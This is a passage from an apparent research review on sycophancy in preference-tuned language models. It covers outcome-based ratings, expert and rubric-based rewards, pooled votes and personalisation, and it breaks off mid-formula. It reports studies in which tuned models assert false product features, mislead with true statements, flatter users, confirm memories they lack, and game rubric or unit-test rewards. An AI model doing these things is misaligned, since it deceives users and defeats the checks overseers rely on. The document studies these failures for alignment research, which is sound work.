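Instructions not to defer to the user had the same side effect of making models less willing to follow trustworthy sources. The drop in deference to users was closely correlated with the drop in deference to those sources. Telling models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference to how far the user's false belief swayed them. The researchers conclude that much factual sycophancy is a failure to weigh evidence properly rather than an attempt to win approval. Preference tuning could still be a cause, because a habit learned from raters could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

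The trade-off is not fixed, however. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly and the user tentatively offered the right answer. Training models just to distrust users could make them reject such corrections. Models whose reasoning was trained instead accepted 65 to 80% of the corrections, depending on the model, and still resisted false suggestions. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the effect of a bare challenge depends on how much the model may write before answering, and that a model with room to reason can find its own mistake. Professionals who ask for very short answers may therefore lose some of this self-correction, unless the model can first reason in text they don't see.

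A blunt correction may also fail because the user won't listen to it. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies telling people that they had behaved badly in a personal conflict. They had a model rewrite human replies to acknowledge the person's point of view, and the verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases. The rewrites still scored higher than the originals on common measures of sycophancy. Training a model against those measures could therefore make it less tactful without making its judgement more independent.

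In their experiment, 200 participants compared original replies with more tactful versions. They rated the tactful versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the gain for model-written replies was only 0.13. They also expected the person being advised to be more likely to listen to the tactful version, and the pattern held among participants who thought that person was in the wrong. But the participants were predicting how someone else would react to moral advice, and the experiment did not test whether tact would make an engineer more likely to fix a faulty part.

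There is less evidence on whether experts actually accept the advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found no clear sign that experts accepted less of an AI adviser's advice after it had disagreed with them more. The estimate leaned slightly towards more acceptance but was too uncertain to rule out an effect in either direction. This result does not support the fear that disagreement drives experts away, but the study did not test whether it matters how politely the adviser disagrees.

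A project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may provide a more direct test. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers separate "numerical" sycophancy, which moves an answer away from the facts towards the user's belief, from "verbal" sycophancy, which is flattery and reassurance. They are varying both in a randomised experiment and measuring how much people's opinions shift and how good their decisions are. They have not yet reported results.

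### Immediate and considered approval

The main objection to this view is that people usually approve of an answer before they can tell whether it helped them. The engineer is entitled to choose her aims, but she can be wrong about whether a review serves them. She wants a bracket that lasts, and she would withdraw her approval of the long review if she knew what it had left out. Respect for her choices is a good reason to give her the length and tone she likes, but not to leave her with a false belief about her design.

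Defenders can accept this and reply that considered approval is still the user's approval, so the remedy is to give users more experience or ask them later. The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who found that individual Arena voters' standards also rose over time. When the same voter judged the same pair of models again, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 2.3 percentage points a month. Since the stronger models kept their share of wins, voters seem to have become more demanding without changing their minds about which model was better. This suggests first preferences don't come only from novelty, but these voters still judged each answer on the spot, without learning what happened when someone used it.

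Defenders can also ask whose judgement would replace the user's. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the researchers' own preferences, because they wrote the raters' instructions and settled difficult cases. They also warn that a business customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for longer, even though those people may not want this. A developer who stops following users' preferences may end up serving such a customer's interests rather than making answers more truthful.

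## The view that the fault lies in who judges and when

A developer can keep preference as the target and change whose preference counts, or when people give it. Supporters hold that preference is a fair target if the judge knows the field, can check the answer and has seen what came of it. Inexpensive feedback usually comes from people who meet none of these conditions. A contractor compares two reviews of a stranger's bracket without knowing about vibration, and the engineer presses thumbs-up before anyone has switched on the pump. On this view, poor feedback causes the trade-off between liked and useful answers, and better feedback would shrink it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that a judgement collected during a conversation can mislead when the consequences arrive later.

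### Judging after the outcome

When a shopper rates a chatbot straight after talking to it, her rating depends on how well she expects her purchase to turn out. The chatbot's answers shape that expectation, so training on such ratings rewards answers that raise it, whether or not the product is any good. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed showing the judge an outcome before the rating. A simulated shopper talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, another language model simulates the result of that decision, and the judge then rates the service. If the model simulating the result never reads the conversation, the chatbot can improve that result only by helping the shopper choose better, not by sounding optimistic.

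In their main test, Liang and colleagues measured both a shopper's satisfaction and how much the shopper benefited. The shopper needs, say, a television with 8K resolution and chooses among three products. The chatbot has a table of their features, while the shopper can see at most the prices. For the benefit score, buying nothing earns 0 and buying a product without the required feature earns −1. Buying a suitable product earns the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when another 8K set costs $800 earns 0.8. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed the benefit score below zero, while training on ratings given after the outcome raised both.

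They then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots:

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Shopping score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to keep or return the item | 64% | 23% |

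People initially liked the honest chatbot about as much as the other one, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer it.

People took part only in the final test. During training, a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, served as the shopper, the judge and the simulator of outcomes, and the chatbots were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The task was also unusually easy to simulate, because a product table shows whether the television has 8K resolution. In the bracket example, a simulator that overlooked vibration would wrongly predict that the design was sound, and the approving review would be rewarded. Liang and colleagues point out that the simulator's errors do not depend on what the assistant tells the user, so they give it no incentive to distort its answers. That removes the reward for false optimism, but the assistant would still learn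 the simulator's mistakes.

Real outcomes would avoid this, but each rating would take months. They also reveal some errors more readily than others. In the study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so if the chatbot wrongly talked a shopper out of a suitable television, the shopper never found out. Similarly, an engineer who scraps a sound bracket on an assistant's advice would not learn that the advice was wrong.

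In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what the models trained on immediate ratings had learned. They varied what the chatbot's table contained about the feature the shopper wanted. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, the untuned model claimed in 12% of cases that the product had it, and the tuned model did so in 68%. When the table left the feature unspecified, tuning raised the rate from 21% to 85%.

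To find out whether the tuned model had lost track of the facts or merely stopped reporting them, they asked it multiple-choice questions and took the probability it gave a statement as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

where a claim counts as 1 if the model asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs, or reliably reverse them, while an index near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. Tuning raised the index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs had stayed fairly accurate, so the change was mostly in its willingness to report them.

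The most harmful form of misleading language after tuning was paltering, or misleading someone with true statements. With other forms held constant, paltering lowered the shopper's score by 0.49 before tuning and by 0.89 after. The long bracket review would be a case of paltering if the model had worked out the resonance but praised the safety margin without mentioning it.

These results come from an extreme form of preference tuning, in which immediate satisfaction was the only reward. Commercial developers also reward correctness. The effect was also smaller with other kinds of assistant. Across 2,400 scenarios, four forms of misleading language became about 8 to 10% more frequent, compared with 27 to 58% in the shopping task. The experiments are good evidence that early ratings can teach a model to mislead, but weak evidence of how much this has happened in products.

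### Asking experts to compare work

A professional may spot a flaw in an answer before it causes a problem. OpenAI used professionals as judges when it tested models on GDPval, a collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, recruited professionals who had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average, and who had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work, some by models and some by other professionals, and justified their choices in writing.

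GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's contractors had, so hiring experts is not enough to produce a consensus. Experts may still be more reliable than contractors, since GDPval's tasks were far harder, taking a professional seven hours on average. But experts may also share a taste in presentation, which more comparisons would not average out. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall, matching or beating the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. It stood out for formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy.

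One reply is that presentation is part of the job. A client cannot use a slide deck whose text runs off the page, so experts who mark it down are judging its benefit to the client. The experts in GDPval also cared about substance, since their most common reason for preferring the human's work was that the model had not fully followed the instructions. But GDPval reports a single choice between whole pieces of work, so we can't tell from the win rate alone how much polish an expert would accept in place of a correct calculation.

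The time experts need is a more serious obstacle. Each comparison took over an hour, and Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine per task for each model. That makes 1,980 comparisons for a single model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers to some 33,000 prompts, which would take one expert more than 16 working years at an hour per prompt. GDPval is an evaluation, and it does not test whether training on expert comparisons would produce a better assistant. Patwardhan and colleagues did train an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other. But an assistant trained against this grader could learn to exploit its mistakes.

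### Turning expert judgement into criteria

Written criteria save expert time because a language model can apply them to any number of answers. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, works this way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar Chinese-language test, reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A criterion might require an answer to send the user to emergency care, or to ask about a medicine before recommending another.

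OpenAI followed it in April 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases covering clinicians' own questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that the score adjusts for length, since longer answers can sway automated graders. Physicians settled the criteria over several rounds of review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version set up for clinicians scored 59.0, while physicians writing their own answers with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* cautions that OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models.

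A gap in the criteria cannot explain every such result, because physicians have also compared answers directly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant above those written by other physicians, for both accuracy and communication. So competent judges can like a model's answers for good reasons, as this view predicts. But the panel did not assess patient outcomes. OpenAI also gives too little detail to credit the gain to expert feedback in training. It describes the criteria as a way to measure progress, and says that physicians' feedback "informs how ChatGPT responds" without explaining how.

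### When criteria become the reward

Researchers have trained smaller models directly on criteria, and these experiments are the main evidence against treating criteria as a simple remedy. The usual reward is a weighted sum:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

When the score is a sum, an answer can make up for one failure with successes elsewhere. If 11 criteria carry equal weight, an answer that omits the referral to emergency care but includes two easy reminders beats one that does the reverse by one-eleventh of the total. Some lists also subtract points for bad behaviour.

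*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that models do learn this. It describes training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a public collection of medical criteria. After training, the model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that practising physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. Its answers also became four times as long. When told only "My baby has a fever", the model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

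The incentive was visible before any training. The researchers edited 300 of the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase produced.

Their remedy is to group the criteria by stage of the consultation and give credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. An easy reminder then earns nothing if the answer misses the urgent decision in the same group. A group also loses its credit if the answer contains a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. This version raised the score on the physicians' main-decision criteria from 26.0 to 36.8 and also did slightly better on the case-by-case criteria. The main-decision score was still far below the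 untrained model's 54.1, although *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of that gap to the untrained model's cautious answers, which left out most of what each case required.

The problem probably lies both in how the criteria are added up and in what they omit. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to omission. When its judges used the criteria, they preferred the trained medical model on 85.8% of prompts; when judges of the same class ignored the criteria and assessed the whole answer, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered only about a third of the loss, so missing criteria could explain much of the rest.

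The damage varies by field. In the same experiments, two judge models that saw no criteria preferred the trained versions for writing and dialogue, and they disagreed completely about science. Language models did all the judging, so physicians might judge the medical answers differently. Medicine may suffer most because one decision often matters more than the rest of the answer, as it does in the bracket review.

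Other researchers try to make criteria harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) studies randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the list the model optimises for keeps changing. It measures gaming by the gap between the scores of the judge used in training and those of a stronger judge from another model family. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training.

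### Stretching scarce expertise

Models can also write the criteria. *ConRub-Med* (2026) had three language models propose medical criteria and kept only those that all three supported. Two medical experts, who did not know the source, found these criteria more clinically relevant than those from a single model. On six of nine benchmarks, a model trained on the shared criteria ranked first among the open models tested. This is a real gain at low cost, though models that learned from similar texts may make the same mistake or overlook the same danger.

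In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) kept an expert involved but consulted it less often. They trained a weaker grader to imitate the expert's written assessments, then trained the assistant against that grader. At intervals, they collected fresh expert assessments of the assistant's latest answers to correct the grader, because an assistant gradually learns to write answers that the grader overrates. When the task was to plan the first experiment for an AI safety research proposal, Claude Haiku 4.5 improved as much with a tenth of the expert assessments as it did when the expert graded every answer. On a story-writing task, graders trained only on the expert's scores, without the reasoning, were much easier to fool.

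The "expert" was a stronger language model, so the result concerns how much a limited amount of good feedback can achieve, not whether human professionals would provide it. The reduction in assessments may also be too small to make human feedback practical. Direct training used roughly 100,000 assessments. At GDPval's rate of an hour each, even a tenth of that would occupy five professionals for a year and cover only one narrow kind of work.

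### Rewards from automatic checks

Developers can check some answers without a judge. They can run a program against unit tests, which compare its output with the right output for chosen inputs, or pass a mathematical proof to software that verifies each step. Ye and Benton credit rewards based on such checks with large improvements in mathematics and programming. The checks don't share raters' preference for agreement. If a check still favours agreement with a user's false belief, Shapira and colleagues regard that as a mistake in how the developer specified it. The developer can correct the check directly instead of estimating the raters' bias and subtracting an agreement penalty.

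Checks cover only part of professional work. Software can confirm the bracket's natural frequency once someone has thought to calculate it, but it cannot easily confirm that a review raised the issues that mattered and left out the rest. Ye and Benton give diplomacy, moral philosophy and AI safety research as examples of work that is hard to check objectively.

A model can also pass a check without doing the task. A program can pass its unit tests by storing the expected outputs and fail on every other input. If a developer built brackets with known faults and rewarded reviews that named them, a model could score well by listing every fault a bracket might have. Combining methods helps with some of this. PhysicianBench, which tests models on tasks in simulated patient records, uses software to verify changes to the record and written criteria to judge the reasoning and documentation. *InclusionMed*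 counts a run as successful only if it passes both.

Removing people's approval from the reward also does not guarantee that a model will stop seeking agreement. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo 3 echoed users' opinions more as it was trained on answers that a program could check. Such a check tests only whether the answer is right, so it does not limit how the model responds to opinions that the check does not cover.

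## The view that one default cannot serve both the public and professionals

OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" in April 2025, when it withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update. It promised users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, including a choice of several default personalities. Simo, OpenAI's applications chief, made the same case in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, citing more than 800 million users, some of whom want very direct answers.

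On this view, tuning can go wrong even if nobody judges answers badly. A warm, padded answer may suit most of the public, while an engineer needs three critical sentences. The harm comes from training one default behaviour on both groups' votes, so the remedy is to give each group its own default. The argument holds only if professionals do want different answers from the public.

### What pooled votes leave out

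Suppose that 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from a warm, padded answer compared with a short, plain one, while the other 20% lose 5. If everyone votes for the answer that serves them better, the warm one wins by four to one. But its average benefit is

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2

so on average users would be better off if everyone got the plain answer. If each group got the answer that suits it, the average would rise to 0.8. Tuning makes the loss harder to escape. A four-to-one vote gives the warm answer a score lead of about 1.4, and a model that began by writing each answer half the time would write the warm one 80% of the time with β at 1, and 99.6% with β at 0.25.

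Pooled ratings don't show who gave them or how much was at stake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay. Training on everyone's ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less often. Most users then have a little less to read, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

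Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. With two answers, this is a majority vote, but with three the result can go against the majority. Suppose 60% of users like a warm answer best, a plain one next and a curt one least, while the other 40% prefer plain to curt and curt to warm. The warm answer wins 60% of its comparisons. The plain answer wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the curt one, so it ranks higher.

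*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats this as a known flaw of Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other one head to head. Here the flaw helps the minority. But with an 80–20 split, the warm answer would win 80% of its comparisons and the plain one 60%, so professionals can't rely on the flaw to help them.

Pooling does no harm if users' departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model then ranks answers by average benefit. The example does not meet this condition because the professionals' losses all fall on the warm answer. The researchers also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many it has. If the professionals lost 1 unit instead of 5, the warm answer would have an average benefit of 0.6 and would be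 the right default, but the votes would be the same.

A developer may still be able to detect that raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. They used a public dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. With either set of ratings alone, the answers explained 77 to 89% of the variation in one model's scores, but this fell to 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets without labelling which was which. A developer could use the same method to find questions on which users want different things, but not to measure how much each group could lose.

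The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, which limits the problem. A request to check a bracket's natural frequency probably comes from someone with engineering training, and a model with one default can be trained to answer it differently from a request for a birthday poem. Pooling ratings does harm when two groups send similar prompts, as when a nurse and a worried parent both ask about a dose. It can also do harm if the reward model applies the public's tastes to professional questions for which it has few ratings.

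### How much benefit pooling can cost

Real votes partly reflect how much people care. People often pick the answer that is worse for them when the difference matters little to them, but rarely when it matters a lot. If choices in the 80–20 example follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with each person's gain or loss as the score difference, the majority picks the warm answer 73% of the time and the minority picks it less than 1% of the time. The warm answer's share of the vote falls from 80% to 59%, but it still wins.

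Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how bad such losses can get. They put each user's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that choices follow the same formula, with c times the difference in benefit as the score difference. A larger c means that people choose the better answer more reliably. They define distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit that a method achieves in the worst case. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

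(c / 2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

which is about 2.5 when c is 5. Unlimited votes do not lower this limit.

Their proof compares a small group with much at stake and a large group with little. Suppose 11% of users gain 1 from a blunt review and nothing from any other answer, while 89% gain 0.05 from any other answer and nothing from the blunt review. If c is 5, the blunt review wins about half its comparisons, and so does every other answer. There is then no basis in the votes for choosing the blunt review, although its average benefit is about two and a half times that of any other answer.

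Standard preference tuning can do worse than this limit. Its distortion can grow exponentially with c when a developer also restricts how far the model may move from its starting point, as developers normally do. The proof relies on raters comparing a very different mix of answers from the one the starting model writes, and Gölz and colleagues do not settle how bad the loss can be when the two mixes match. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the limit. It looks for a mix of answers that no other permitted mix would beat more than half the time, instead of scoring answers.

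These are worst cases, so they can't be used to estimate how much benefit ChatGPT's users lose. They show that collecting more votes won't necessarily solve the problem. That result is the main theoretical support for treating the groups separately.

The same mathematics applies to Chatbot Arena, which also fits one set of Bradley-Terry scores to all votes. Gölz and colleagues say its top-ranked model could be much less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one. But professionals are not always the minority among voters. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed 135,634 Arena judgements from 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and related topics. Programmers therefore have a large say in the ranking, while an engineer who designs brackets probably has very little.

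Jung and colleagues also found that the models' ranking changed with the type of prompt. They built a tool that lets people choose which prompts count and by how much. The tool would help a firm choose a model for its engineers, but it would not change how that model behaves.

### Personality settings and written instructions

ChatGPT users can choose among seven personalities in the "Base style and tone" setting, according to Coursera's *What Is a ChatGPT Personality?*. The example traits pictured in OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* are "Witty", "Opinionated" and "Poetic". According to the software-testing company TestDevLab, OpenAI says its tone settings change the assistant's demeanour and formatting but not its factual reasoning. If so, a setting could make the bracket review shorter and less flattering, which is part of what the engineer needs, but it would not make the model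 look for the resonance.

Users can request a change in substance through written instructions. The engineer could tell the assistant to list what she has not checked before commenting on what she has. Earlier evidence suggests that such requests have some effect, since the reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested selected less sycophantic answers after the user had asked for truthful ones. But instructions can also have too broad an effect. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less likely to follow trustworthy sources.

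Neither remedy helps people who leave the settings alone, and OpenAI's April 2025 statement did not say how many people write custom instructions. The 80–20 example shows why the number matters. Let s be the share of each group that would switch away from a default that doesn't suit it. The average benefit is then

warm default: s − 0.2

plain default: 0.8 × s

If one user in ten switches, the warm default leaves people worse off by 0.1 on average, while the plain default leaves them better off by 0.08. The plain default is better unless everyone switches, because a professional with the wrong answer loses more than a member of the public does. If the professional's loss were 1 instead of 5, the warm default would be better. So a developer who offers settings still has to decide whom the default should serve, and needs to know how much each group could lose.

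### Learning what one user wants

An assistant could spare users this effort by working out their preferences. In *POPI*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one language model to turn a user's history, profile or past choices into a short written summary, which a second model reads before answering. The first model earns a higher reward when its summary helps the second distinguish answers the user preferred from those they rejected. The method generally improved personalisation on four benchmarks, and its summaries also worked with commercial models that the researchers could not retrain.

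However, matching past choices measures approval. If the engineer has tended to choose reviews that praised her work, an accurate summary will record that she likes praise. The method also assumes that a user's preferences change little between prompts. But the engineer may want three blunt sentences about vibration and a patient explanation of the liability clause in her pump contract, and one summary could easily suit only one of these.

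A user's follow-up message can show what they wanted from an answer. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) show the model the user's next message and recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its original answer. Training then lowers the probability of words that the message made less likely and raises that of the others. If a user asks for a yes or no, gets a full sentence and complains, the extra words become less likely.

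The method quickly adapts a model to a user's preferred style. The researchers simulated a user who liked concise, casual summaries written for beginners. After 50 exchanges, the adapted model won over 85% of comparisons with the original. When they reversed the simulated user's preferences, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

There is less evidence on substance. Training the small model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations, chosen because they contained feedback, raised its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 62.5 to 63.3. Training on randomly chosen conversations barely changed that score and slightly lowered performance on mathematics and coding. Both experiments pooled many people's messages, so they did not test whether learning from one professional makes answers more correct for that person.

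Users' follow-up messages could supply the delayed judgement that thumbs buttons lack. An engineer who reports that her bracket cracked gives the model an outcome to learn from. But if she rejects a correct diagnosis and insists that the bolts are the problem, training on her reply could make the model less likely to give that diagnosis next time. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' replies may reward evasive or misleading answers.

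A company can also build a version for one profession. The version of ChatGPT for clinicians outscored GPT-5.4 on OpenAI's own test, so such a version can improve more than tone. But patients might also be better off with the clinicians' version, so this result is limited support for separate defaults. A stronger case would need evidence that some answers help one group and harm the other.

### Does knowing the user make a model more agreeable?

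Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared nine models' answers with and without a description of the user. GPT-4o wrote descriptions of 500 fictional users from random combinations of traits such as age, education, income and personality. For the personalised answers, the models received one of these descriptions with each prompt but no instruction on how to use it. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then compared each personalised answer with the ordinary one, so 50% in the table means no difference.

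| How often the judge picked the personalised answer as | Personal advice | Moral judgement |
|---|---|---|
| More emotionally validating | 65.8% | 63.8% |
| More hedged | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| More accepting of the user's framing | 26.8% | 50.9% |

The advice task used 250 questions from online forums. Knowing about the user made the models warmer and less direct, but also more likely to question how the user framed the problem. The moral task used 250 posts by people whom other forum members had judged in the wrong. The models became warmer in this task too, but did not shift blame away from the user.

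The result was less reassuring in debates, where a model defended a position and the user then strongly agreed or disagreed. The judge rated the personalised reply as more "open" 70.4% of the time. In one model, even a sentence or two of demographic detail produced the effect, while an unrelated passage about Washington, DC did not. But the judge was told to count hedging, questions and acknowledgements as openness, so an "open" reply could still defend the original position.

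Kelley and Riedl also ran ten-round debates with Qwen3 235B on both sides. Giving the defender a description of its opponent did not significantly change how often it reversed its position. It reversed significantly more often when the opponent argued from personal experience, feelings and relationships. The same pattern appeared when simulated users pushed for something that conflicted with their own long-term goal. These results come from changing how the user argued, so they don't show that a stored profile makes a model give in.

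Kelley and Riedl conclude that personalisation strengthens a model's independence when it gives advice and weakens it when it acts as the user's peer. A design review is closer to advice than to peer conversation, so the result is encouraging for the engineer. But the evidence is indirect, because the fictional users had an employment status but no specified profession, and a language model did all the judging.

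A further test used 999 multiple-choice questions on law and philosophy. When the user strongly endorsed a wrong answer, the models' accuracy fell by about 14 or 15 percentage points on average. Adding a description of the user made the fall only about one point larger, and most models agreed with the wrong answer no more often than before. The user's stated belief caused most of the fall, and separate defaults for the public and professionals would not prevent that.

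### A model that flatters one person better

Real histories include the user's opinions and earlier requests as well as personality traits, and may show what kind of answer the user welcomed. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of interactions from each of 38 people. Models tended to give more overly affirmative answers when they had this context, and profiles drawn from memory were associated with the largest increases, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the history.

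This looks less favourable than Kelley and Riedl's results, perhaps because the models had different information about the user. A random list of traits gives little indication of which conclusion the user hopes to hear, while a real history may make it obvious. But information about the user's views does not explain everything, since Jain and colleagues found that some models became more sycophantic even with synthetic context that came from no user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards sycophancy to both a broader description of the user and a match with the user's identity.

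The way an assistant stores memories may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that memory systems, which extract short snippets from earlier conversations and insert them into later ones, may increase sycophancy. A snippet could record that the engineer considers her bracket sound but omit that she never checked vibration.

*OP-Bench* (2026) identifies another risk, that the assistant confirms a memory it doesn't have. If the engineer wrote, "As we established last week, vibration isn't an issue", an agreeable assistant might confirm a check that nobody made.

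Professionals may also choose the setting that pleases them. The engineer can try two personalities and see at once which she enjoys, but she can't see what each would have left out of a review. Even if she prefers bluntness, she may just like how rigorous it sounds. Choosing in advance does have one advantage over giving a thumbs-up, because she can ask for criticism before she has a design to defend. But this helps only if the assistant keeps following her instruction after she dislikes the result, and an assistant that learns from her replies might gradually stop following it.

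## Whether professional users prefer different answers

The clearest way to test whether professionals and the public want different answers would be to show both groups the same answers to the same questions and compare their choices. Voting sites can't do this, because each voter writes their own prompt. If engineers vote differently from other people, they may prefer different answers, or they may ask different questions, on which different models do well.

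### Votes on expert prompts

In November 2025, LMArena began publishing a separate ranking for expert prompts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares this ranking with the general one for 139 models, using data from 1 December 2025 with style control applied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 scored almost the same on general prompts, at 1460 and 1465. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 scored 1545 and Grok 4.1 scored 1440. Versions of GPT-4o scored 29 to 39 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones.

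These are Elo scores, which put Bradley-Terry scores on a scale borrowed from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

Excluding ties, voters would choose Opus 4.5 over Grok 4.1 about 49% of the time on general prompts and 65% on expert ones.

LMArena tags prompts as expert from their text alone, without checking whether the voters who wrote them are experts. According to LMArena's *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories*, a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each prompt shows an expert's reasoning and framing, and about 5.5% of prompts receive the tag. An Arena (2026) help page describes these as "prompts created by expert contributors", but the method can't establish that the contributors are experts. For example, one tagged prompt asks how Kakutani's fixed-point theorem helps to prove that Nash equilibria exist, which either an economist or a student with a problem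 sheet might ask.

The tag is still somewhat informative, since people who write advanced questions probably know more about the subject than most visitors. LMArena also compared its expert ranking with GDPval, where working professionals judged the answers. Of the five models in both rankings, Claude Opus 4.1 came first each time and Grok 4 and GPT-4o came last, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. This is encouraging, but five models are too few to show that the tag can stand in for real professionals.

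The most suggestive case is Grok. Grok 4 scored 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, while its successor, Grok 4.1, scored 25 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones. In rankings published a few weeks apart, their expert scores were nearly the same, at 1434 and 1440, so almost all of the newer model's gain came from ordinary prompts. This could be because xAI, which makes Grok, tuned the model to please the public in ways that don't impress people with harder questions, or because the new version was better at conversation and writing but no better at mathematics.

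There are fewer figures for 2026. Arena was still using its expert ranking in April, when it added GPT-5.5 High, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). According to traeai's summary of Arena's rankings, GPT-5.5 High does well on expert tasks, while Muse Spark and Grok 4.20 lag there despite strengths elsewhere. This second-hand summary can't establish how large the gaps are. Since May 2026, the general ranking has also included votes from ordinary chats that Arena turned into comparisons, and these tend to involve longer and harder prompts. The general and expert rankings could therefore move closer together even if neither group's preferences change.

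### Votes sorted by profession

Scale AI, a data-labelling company, knows what its contributors do for a living. They can chat with many models through its chat application, which sometimes offers them two answers to choose between. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) analysed 108,176 of these comparisons from May 2024 to November 2025. They took each contributor's most recent job title from a résumé and used a language model to sort the titles into 12 professions.

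To find out whether profession mattered, the researchers fitted two statistical models to the votes. The first predicted each vote from the competing assistants and the style of their answers. The second also used the voter's profession, which added 209 adjustable numbers. Extra numbers always improve the fit a little, even if they describe nothing real, so a better fit is evidence that profession mattered only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain.

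The likelihood ratio measures this as twice the gain in the log-probability of the observed votes. If profession made no difference, it would average 209 and exceed 278 only about once in a thousand tries. Gu and colleagues got 392.62, and 304.65 after accounting for the topic of the prompt. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce either value.

Statistical significance shows that a difference exists, not that it is large, and with over 100,000 votes a test can pick up very small ones. The same figures allow a rough estimate of the size. If the test used all the votes and the answers were evenly matched, then

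typical shift in the chance of winning ≈ ½ × √((likelihood ratio − 209) / number of votes)

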